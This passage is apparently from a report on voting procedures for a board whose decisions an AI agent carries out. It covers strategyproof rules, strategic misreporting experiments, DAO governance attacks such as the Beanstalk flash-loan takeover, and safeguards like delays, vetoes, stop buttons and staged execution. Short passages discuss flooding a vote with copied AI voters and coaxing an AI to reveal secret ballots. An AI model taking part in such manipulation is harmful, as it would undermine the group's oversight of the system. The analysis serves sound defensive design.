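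This doesn't contradict Gibbard's result about lotteries, which covers every possible ranking of the outcomes. Weighted sums of features allow fewer rankings, so more rules are strategyproof. The weighted-sum assumption fails when clauses depend on one another.

Deciding each question by majority vote can still disappoint most members. Suppose five people vote on three equally important clauses. One wants yes, yes, no; one wants no, no, no; one wants no, yes, yes; and two want yes, no, yes. The first and third clauses pass and the second fails, so three of the five members lose on two of the three clauses.

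### One model that stands in for a lottery

Random dictatorship also fits this framework. The group can draw a new member for each question instead of drawing one member to decide everything. This gives everyone the same expected welfare. In the delivery example, the agent would take the extra meals every time in the first kind of choice and 40% of the time in the second. The total welfare is 8.9, about 15% below the best possible.

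Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery is unnecessary, because a single model that chooses at random in the right proportions can have the same impact vector, which leaves everyone's expected welfare unchanged. For example, an agent that follows the Bradley–Terry formula and values a meal at 1.42 and an hour at 0.54 takes the extra meals 99% of the time in the first kind of choice and 40% of the time in the second. The agent can get as close to 100% as the board likes but never reach it, which is typical of questions on which everybody agrees. With many kinds of choice and few features, the model may differ from the lottery on particular questions but still have the same overall impact.

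To measure the welfare lost, they estimated individuals' preferences from four sets of recorded choices and compared random dictatorship with the model that would maximise total welfare. The majority margin is the average gap between the share of people on the larger side of a question and the share on the smaller side.

| Choices | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
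| Which answer from a language model is better | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable crash | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The lottery reduces welfare more when people are more evenly divided. The food dataset has only 19 people, compared with 2,387 in the language-model dataset. The welfare figures also depend on comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

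In the worst case, the loss from random dictatorship has no limit. If a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, the lottery usually follows the majority and greatly harms the few. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find that pattern in their data. When people chose consistently, random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than the other methods in the study. In the language-model data, though, it still left some people worse off than a coin toss would.

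They also describe a version that maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. This protects people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, and it lowers average welfare somewhat. But it depends on how strongly people say they prefer each option, so they can again gain by exaggerating.

The assumption that valuations are weighted sums of features held up fairly well when checked against four datasets. Allowing each feature's value to rise or fall at a changing rate predicted people's choices clearly better only in the kidney dataset, and ignoring such effects reduced welfare by at most 4% in any of the four. The framework suits an AI that makes many similar decisions, but it offers little to a board that must choose once among three unrelated spending plans.

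Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that misreporting was not yet a major issue for chatbots but would probably matter more as AI makes more consequential decisions. Until then, a group may lose more from a lottery than from false reports.

### When a manipulable rule is the better choice

On the five-member board, if all 7,776 profiles are equally likely and everybody is honest, the Borda winner averages 6.91 points out of a possible 10. The winner under random dictatorship averages exactly 6, because the drawn member gives it 2 points and each of the other four gives it 1 on average. An option chosen without looking at the votes would average 5.

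Suppose that one member exploits every profitable misreport under the Borda rule. Such misreports exist in 28.5% of profiles, and each lowers the score for the board as a whole by at most one point, so the average is still at least 6.62. By this measure, the board loses less by tolerating a lone manipulator than by switching to the lottery. The measure favours the Borda rule, though, and several members misreporting at once can do more damage, as when C wins although everyone prefers B. Rules that resist manipulation better than Borda reduce that danger without a lottery.

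A manipulable rule is therefore often the best choice when there are three or more options that can't be ordered along a line or split into independent questions. The case for one is stronger if members can't predict one another's ballots well and the board's own tests find few ways to gain by misreporting preferences. It is weaker if one member has much better information than the rest, or if the same narrow split comes up every month. In those cases, the board should consider reducing the choice to two options and having someone with no stake in the result choose them.

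Members' dislike of lying also reduces strategic voting under a manipulable rule. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) studies how to design procedures that use this dislike, for instance by asking questions that have a concrete true answer instead of offering abstract messages. For a board, this probably means explicitly asking members for their true ranking rather than asking them to distribute points.

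The table compares the rules. The last column assumes that the AI acts as soon as the vote is over.

| Rule | Group size | Options | If nobody can undo the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Any | Two | Suitable, especially if one option is to do nothing |
| Median rule | Any | Any number on one line | Suitable, with a more cautious position than the median |
| Majority on each question | Any | Many, if the questions are independent | Suitable if no combination of answers is dangerous |
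| Random dictatorship | Safer in large groups, where each member has less chance of being drawn | Any number | Unsuitable unless every option is tolerable |
| Payments | Any, if members are similarly wealthy and can't collude | Any number with a price | Rarely suitable |
| Minimax or Split Cycle | Small, without organised factions | Three or more | Only if tests find few profitable misreports |
| Instant-runoff | Large, or with organised factions | Three or more | Only if tests find few profitable misreports |

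A board of five choosing irreversibly among three unrelated plans has no good strategyproof rule. It can use one of the last two rows, or hold a vote between two options and accept that this gives power to whoever picks the two options.

### People misreport even when it can't help them

A strategyproof rule removes the reward for misreporting, but some members will misreport anyway. The best evidence comes from the system that assigns new American doctors to hospital training programmes. Students rank programmes, and an algorithm called deferred acceptance first considers each student for their top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who move on to their next choice and may displace someone there. No placement is final until the process ends, so a student loses nothing by ranking an unlikely programme first.

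In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) tested 1,714 medical students just after they had submitted their real rankings. The students ranked five hypothetical programmes, each worth a gift card of a stated value, and knew that the algorithm used in the real match would assign them. Every student had some chance at every programme, so the best strategy was to rank the programmes by value, but 23% did not. Misreporting was related to reasoning ability, overconfidence, advice, trust in the programmes and the randomly assigned test score that set how competitive each student was.

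People also describe their real rankings this way. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones) reports a survey at 23 medical schools in which 17% of students said their ranking was not truthful, and 5% gave strategic reasons. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) found that 63% of 140 students at one medical school expected their own perceived competitiveness to influence their ranking at least moderately.

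*Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) compared deferred acceptance with two manipulable methods. Parents ranked seven schools and could earn £55 by getting their top choice. Only 26% ranked the schools honestly under deferred acceptance, compared with 29% and 23% under the manipulable methods, and the differences were not statistically significant. Misunderstanding can't explain most of the dishonest rankings, since 88% of participants passed a test on the instructions.

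The strategyproof method, deferred acceptance, still protected people better. False rankings never helped the people who submitted them and usually left the result unchanged. Under the other methods, false rankings changed the result more often and hurt more of the people who submitted them. Freer and colleagues also note that earlier experiments consistently found much more misreporting under Boston's old method, where the advantage of a false ranking is easy to see. This suggests that a board may get about as many honest ballots from a rule whose weaknesses are hard to spot as from a strategyproof one, at least until members have advisers that can spot those weaknesses.

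The same thing happens when money is involved. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method extends this idea to other decisions. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) recounts that people in laboratory experiments systematically bid an amount other than the item's worth to them, but do better when they can watch the price rise on a clock and see others drop out.

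A review, *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), groups the explanations into mistakes about incentives and unusual preferences, such as wanting to avoid the disappointment of missing a first choice. Mistakes about incentives should be rarer in a majority vote between two options, which is much simpler than a matching algorithm. The median rule is probably riskier, because people are used to exaggerating in negotiations. Suppose the favourites are A, A, B, C and C, so B would win. If the member who wants B reports C to counter the two A supporters, the median becomes C and that member loses their first choice.

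An AI adviser could help prevent such mistakes, because under a strategyproof rule it can always recommend an honest ballot without forecasting how others will vote. But members still have to believe the advice. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) makes the general point that strategyproofness doesn't guarantee that participants will recognise, trust or follow the honest strategy.

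### Changing the voters or the options

A strategyproof rule ensures only that no member can gain by casting a false ballot. Someone may still try to change who votes or what they vote on. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum 2024, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute) treats strategic voting as one of many ways to manipulate an AI that follows a group's values. Others include restricting membership to allies, asking loaded questions, limiting the available answers, hacking the count and pressuring the system's designers.

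The paper's examples are mostly political, such as gerrymandering and voter suppression, because few AI systems of this kind exist. It doesn't measure whether people turn to these methods when false ballots stop working. That is an inference, but the five-member board shows the incentive. Under the median rule, the two B supporters can't gain by misreporting. But if they get two more B supporters appointed, four of the seven members favour B, and B wins. They can also keep A off the list of plans, which makes B the A supporters' favourite and the vote unanimous.

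AI could make the membership problem worse. Baum notes that if AI systems ever count as members of the group, someone could create many more of them by copying software. Under random dictatorship, a person who added 95 copies of an AI voter to the board of five would win the draw 95% of the time, even if every ballot were honest.

A group can't solve this by permanently fixing its membership and its list of options. Baum counts the women's suffrage campaign as a good manipulation, since it changed the result of votes by including people who should have been able to vote all along. The group also can't use its own values to settle who belongs and what the options are, because those values depend on who belongs to it and how it combines their views. Somebody has to decide these things on other grounds before the vote.

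For a single vote, the board can at least settle the list of voters before anyone proposes a plan, and let every member add plans to the ballot so that nobody can keep one off. How safe an open ballot is depends on the voting rule. If the board holds a majority vote on each plan against doing nothing, a reckless plan needs three votes out of five, but under random dictatorship one member can give it a one-in-five chance by writing it down.

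## Running the vote: secrecy, delay and veto before the AI acts

After a board has chosen the voting rule, the voters and the options, it still has to decide what members will know when they vote and how long the AI will wait before acting on the result. What members know affects how easily they can misreport their preferences, while the delay mainly affects how much damage a bad result can do.

### How much a straw poll gives away

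Suppose the five-member board holds a straw poll before its Borda vote, and everybody answers honestly. One A supporter then considers demoting B by voting A, C, B. If the others vote as they answered, the risk depends on how much of the poll the chair publishes.

| What the chair publishes | Effect of voting A, C, B, as far as the member can tell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Switches the result to A in 98 of the 1,296 combinations of other ballots, and to C in 168 |
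| That B leads | Switches the result to A in 98 combinations, and to C in 70 |
| The winner of each head-to-head comparison | May elect A and cannot elect C |
| The point totals | Certain to elect A |

Learning that B leads rules out every case in which the misreport would have turned a win for A into a loss. A member who values B halfway between A and C now gains on average by misreporting, whereas without the poll they would have lost on average. The head-to-head results remove the remaining risk, which is that C wins. An option's Borda score is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all ballots, so A, which beats both rivals, has at least 6 points. C loses to both and has at most 4 points, or 5 with the one point the misreport adds, so it cannot overtake A.

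Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues studied such partial information in general in *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information*. They call a misreport safe if, given what the voter knows, it might help and cannot hurt. If voters know only who is winning, some still have safe misreports under plurality, Borda, Copeland and minimax, but none do under the veto rule. If they know only the head-to-head winners, plurality becomes immune to safe misreports in large enough groups, but Borda and Copeland do not. They also prove that once voters know the winner, learning more can never make a manipulable rule immune.

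By their strict standard, the A supporter who knows only that B leads has no safe misreport, because C might win. But a member willing to take that risk can still gain on average by misreporting.

Members can also lie in the poll. If the two B supporters answer C, B, A, the totals are 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. The A supporters think they are winning, so they see no reason to demote B. Everyone then votes honestly, and B beats A by 7 points to 6.

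### Tyszler and Schram's experiment

Tyszler and Schram (2011), in *Information and Strategic Voting*, tested how information affects real voters. They divided 288 students in Amsterdam into 24 groups of 12, and each group held 40 plurality votes among three options. Before each vote, the software randomly gave each student one of three rankings: ABC, BCA or CAB. A student earned 10 points if their first choice won and 1 point if their last choice won, at €0.05 a point. The second choice was worth 3 points in half of the groups and 8 in the others. Half of the groups learned how many members had each ranking.

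The table gives the share of votes that voters cast for their second choice. Under plurality with three options, voting for a second choice is the only misreport that can benefit the voter.

| Value of second choice | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5% | 17% |
| 8 points | 19% | 25% |

Information more than tripled strategic voting when the second choice was worth little. The smaller rise in the other groups was not statistically significant. Students whose favourite had the least support responded most to it and voted strategically more often than honestly.

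The information also helped members coordinate. The option with the most first-choice support won at least 93% of the votes when members knew one another's preferences, compared with 72% to 88% when they didn't. With these rankings, it's debatable whether this is a success for polls, as Tyszler and Schram consider it. If the group splits five, four and three in the order given above, A has the most first-choice support, but seven of the twelve members prefer C to A.

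The experimenters gave the students accurate information, so nobody could mislead the others as the B supporters did in the straw poll. A board with more at stake than a few cents a vote might also react more strongly.

### Voting in rounds

Some groups repeat a vote until nobody wants to change their ballot. On the five-member board, one A supporter sees after the first round that B is narrowly ahead and switches to A, C, B. The B supporters cannot counter this by changing their own ballots, so the voting stops and A wins.

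In other cases voters may keep changing their ballots forever. Of the rules that Endriss and colleagues consider, only plurality and the veto rule are known to settle when voters can see every ballot and always make their best reply. If voters see only the current winner, start with honest ballots and make only safe changes, one voter at a time, Copeland and minimax always settle on a winner. Borda does too if voters change their ballots as little as possible. But a stable winner isn't necessarily a good one. A board that wants several rounds of discussion can debate the plans without counting votes in between.

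### Secret and open ballots

An open roll call gives later voters the same advantage a poll would. An A supporter who votes last can see the other four ballots and cast the vote that elects A.

In many blockchain organisations, usually called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), members vote with tradable tokens and software often carries out the results. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) found in *Perils of current DAO governance* that the vast majority of votes on the blockchain itself are not secret. Some are visible as soon as members cast them, while others stay encrypted only until voting ends. A large holder can signal support for a proposal, profit as the token price moves, and switch sides just before the vote closes. Vote buyers can check that sellers voted as agreed. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* reports that, according to a blockchain researcher,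 a last-minute ballot gave an attacker control of a DAO in October 2026.

Open ballots deter some lies. A board member who has praised plan B for weeks would have to explain why they ranked it last. Members who represent other people may also owe them an account of how they voted. But open ballots also let a powerful colleague punish an honest vote.

A compromise is to collect sealed ballots and publish them with names after the deadline. Nobody can then react to anyone else's ballot in that vote, and members still expect to answer for their own. However, a vote buyer can still check how members voted, and an AI adviser can use the ballots to forecast the next vote. For a board that votes every month on similar questions, the harm from better forecasts probably outweighs the benefit of deterrence, so the board should keep its ballots secret permanently.

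Removing names from the ballots may not keep votes secret. If members rank ten options, a vote buyer can tell a seller to put the last seven in a particular order, one of 5,040, and look for that order among the anonymous ballots. On a board of five, even the totals reveal a lot, because each member can subtract their own ballot. The safest course is to announce only the winner and let a trusted outsider check the count, though the outsider then knows how everyone voted. Manzano Kharman and Smyth find the same weakness in a blockchain system whose coordinator decrypts the ballots. This suggests that an AI that carries out the result or advises members shouldn't store the ballots, since a member might get it to reveal them.

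### When software carries out the result

Blockchain organisations are the closest working example of automatic execution. In April 2022 an attacker took over a vote at Beanstalk, which ran a digital currency. The attacker borrowed money that had to be repaid within the same transaction and used it to acquire enough voting tokens to approve transferring Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. Dotcom's *Common Vulnerabilities* explains that emergency proposals had no delay, so the software executed the transfer at once. The attack took 13 seconds and made a profit of $77 million to $80 million, depending on the source.

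The lending organisation Compound had more time. On 28 July 2024 its members voted 682,191 to 633,636 to move about $24 million of its tokens into a product run by a group called the Golden Boys. According to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, only 57 addresses voted. Members had already rejected a smaller version, with 88% of votes against, and the group had withdrawn an earlier one. On 29 July, before the transfer took effect, the group cancelled the proposal under a settlement that promised 30% of Compound's reserves to members who lock up their tokens. The Defiant's *Compound Governance Attack Reveals Inherent Vulnerabilities Of DAOs* reports that Compound had threatened to use a central override to strip the group's voting power.

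In both cases, the attackers acquired votes and cast them for the outcome they wanted. The choice was between yes and no, where honesty is the best strategy, so they had nothing to gain by misreporting their preferences. The cases are evidence about what happens between a result and its execution, and have no bearing on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

A board that ties members' pay to their votes to reward good voting risks rewarding false ballots, a problem that a yes-or-no vote doesn't otherwise have. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, model delegates who care only about their pay and must decide whether a proposal is good. If one answer looks more likely from the start, no payment rule makes honest voting strictly best at every level of effort.

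### AI agents in these organisations

AI agents already act for some blockchain organisations, but there is little evidence of them voting with real stakes. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes agents that trade automatically and a platform, Virtuals, whose users govern AI agents and direct their design. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined 750 project descriptions and found only 10 that describe agents taking part in governance, including a voting delegate called Governatooorr. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes an organisation that would accept AI agents' combined scores as its final decision, with no human oversight, but this is only a design.

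In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight organisations, and its choices agreed closely with the actual results. However, its instructions included an analysis of how the votes had come in over time, so some of the agreement may come from following whichever option was ahead, which an agent couldn't do in a sealed vote. Most of the proposals also had only two real options, so the test provides little evidence about strategic voting.

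*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review, found that none of the five AI governance systems it covered had run in a live organisation with real stakes. It also found no organisation that limits the share of votes AI agents may hold. If three members of a five-person board use the same AI proxy, a single fault in that proxy could decide every vote.

### Delay

A delay between the result and the action gives people time to notice a mistake or an attack. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) describes a proposal that threatened a treasury of about $1.2 million. The delay helped only because the exchange Binance was watching and spotted the proposal less than 48 hours before it could take effect.

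Delay does much less to prevent misreports. Even after a month's wait, the five-member board would not know that a ballot was false. If nobody can stop the AI during the wait, the result is also just as certain to take effect, so voters have the same incentive to misreport.

Delays can be harmful when a group needs to act quickly. Dotcom recounts how a faulty update at Compound let users claim about $70 million in tokens they weren't owed, while a mandatory waiting period delayed the fix. The suggested remedy is a separate, faster process that can only pause the system. For an AI agent, this would be a stop button that any board member can press immediately, while new instructions still have to wait. A member could abuse the button by pressing it repeatedly, so each pause should expire unless other members support it.

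Someone can also use the delay to change what the group approved. In May 2023 an attacker won a vote at Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, with a proposal that looked like an earlier one. After it passed, the attacker replaced its code and took control of the organisation. A board faces the same risk if "plan A" is a shared document that people can edit after the vote. The board should save the exact text before voting and have the AI carry out that version.

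### Veto

A veto can stop a harmful action even when a majority supports it, but it also lets its holder influence which other option wins. Suppose the board's chair supports B and can veto the winner, which leads to a new vote without that option. If A wins, the chair can veto it, and B will then beat C by five votes to none. Aave, another lending organisation, has a guardian whose veto can force a new vote, according to Rekt.

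The chair has less power if a veto means that the AI does nothing. A chair who prefers A to inaction then has no reason to veto A, though the threat of a veto may still persuade some members to support B. A veto gives even less power if its holder has no stake in the options and may object only on grounds set in advance, such as illegality or a risk of irreversible harm. Someone still has to judge whether an objection meets those grounds, so some discretion always remains.

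The rules also need to define what happens when a veto holder does not respond. At Swerve Finance, certain people had to sign each decision before it took effect, and the organisation stopped functioning when they could not be found. If silence counts as consent instead, an attacker can get a decision through by acting while the veto holder is away.

### Staged and reversible execution

An AI can carry out a plan in stages, starting with the parts that are easy to undo. If it releases a €100,000 budget in ten equal monthly payments, a board that finds a problem in the first month can stop the rest and lose at most €10,000. Working in stages limits the harm from misreports as well as attacks, because members can stop a plan that turns out badly without proving that anybody lied.

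Reversing an action can also hurt people who had nothing to do with it. In September 2026 someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens and won control of applications holding $9.5 million on Neutron, a blockchain that was being wound down. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that operators paused Neutron and then the larger Cosmos Hub network. This limited the loss to $1.8 million, but everyone who used Cosmos Hub had to wait about 24 hours.

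The attacker kept the money that had left before the pause, so anyone trying to defeat staged execution will try to put the irreversible step first. Steps may also be dangerous if someone can carry out one without the next. Dotcom describes how Sonne Finance approved a plan to open a new lending market and immediately place a protective first order. Because anyone could trigger each step, an attacker opened the market, placed their own order instead and stole $20 million. A board should therefore approve the sequence of steps along with the plan, and specify which ones the AI must complete together.

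### A confirming second vote

The board could also vote on whether to carry out the winning plan or do nothing. Members could then reject a plan that won only because votes for better ones were split. The extra vote takes time and keeps the board from acting if members disagree about every plan.

A confirmation vote wouldn't reverse the result of the false ballot on the five-member board. A wins the first vote, and its three supporters then confirm it by three votes to two. If confirmation needs four votes, the two B supporters can block A, but they can also use that power to bargain.

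The second vote is easy to game if rejecting the winner leads to a rerun. Suppose everybody votes honestly at first and B wins by 7 points to 6. After seeing the totals, the A supporters reject B by three votes to two, and one of them gives B fewer points in the rerun. If the AI instead does nothing after a rejection, an A supporter who prefers B to inaction has no reason to reject B.

Taken alone, the vote between the winning plan and inaction is strategyproof, but the full procedure has more than two possible outcomes. A member who wants the AI to do nothing might support C in the first vote because C is the plan most likely to lose to inaction in the second.

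The rules for any further vote should be in place before the first vote. At Compound, the Golden Boys won on their third attempt, after gathering more votes. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that an organisation approved its own closure on a second attempt, after cutting the minimum turnout from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. Both were repeat attempts rather than confirming votes, but a board that can lower its threshold between votes invites the same tactic.

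### Looking for misreports afterwards

Strategic voting can leave traces, such as a member ranking a strong rival below a plan that nobody seems to want, casting a ballot that contradicts the reasons they gave in the meeting, or suddenly changing their ranking after a poll. A trace is more suspicious if the change could have affected the result. On the five-member board, the only false ballot that helps an A supporter is A, C, B, so it is the one to look for.

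A ballot that looks strategic can be sincere. Suppose 20 of 100 A supporters truly prefer C to B, and 12 of the other 80 falsely claim to. The count then includes 32 ballots that rank A first, C second and B third, and an inspector who treated them all as false would be wrong about 20. Members also change their minds during a discussion, and a poll may prompt them to reconsider a plan they had ignored.

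The inspector can't prove a misreport without knowing the member's true preferences. Tyszler and Schram give this as a reason for studying strategic voting in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the preferences. Surveys are a poor substitute because the answers are noisy and may be strategic. The reasons members give for their rankings have the same weakness, and an AI adviser can easily write a plausible case for ranking C above B.

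A group could test for strategic voting over many votes by tossing a coin before each one to decide whether to publish a straw poll. If members demote the leading rival more often when they have seen the poll, this would provide evidence of strategic voting without identifying who did it. But detecting a rise from 15% to 25% in the share of ballots that demote the rival would take about 500 ballots, or more than eight years of monthly votes on a board of five.

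Discarding suspicious ballots would be worse than leaving them in. If the board throws out the one ballot that ranks A, C, B, the other four give B 6 points and A 4, so B wins. Whoever judges that ballot's sincerity therefore chooses what the AI does, and if the member really preferred C to B, the board has overturned an honest result.
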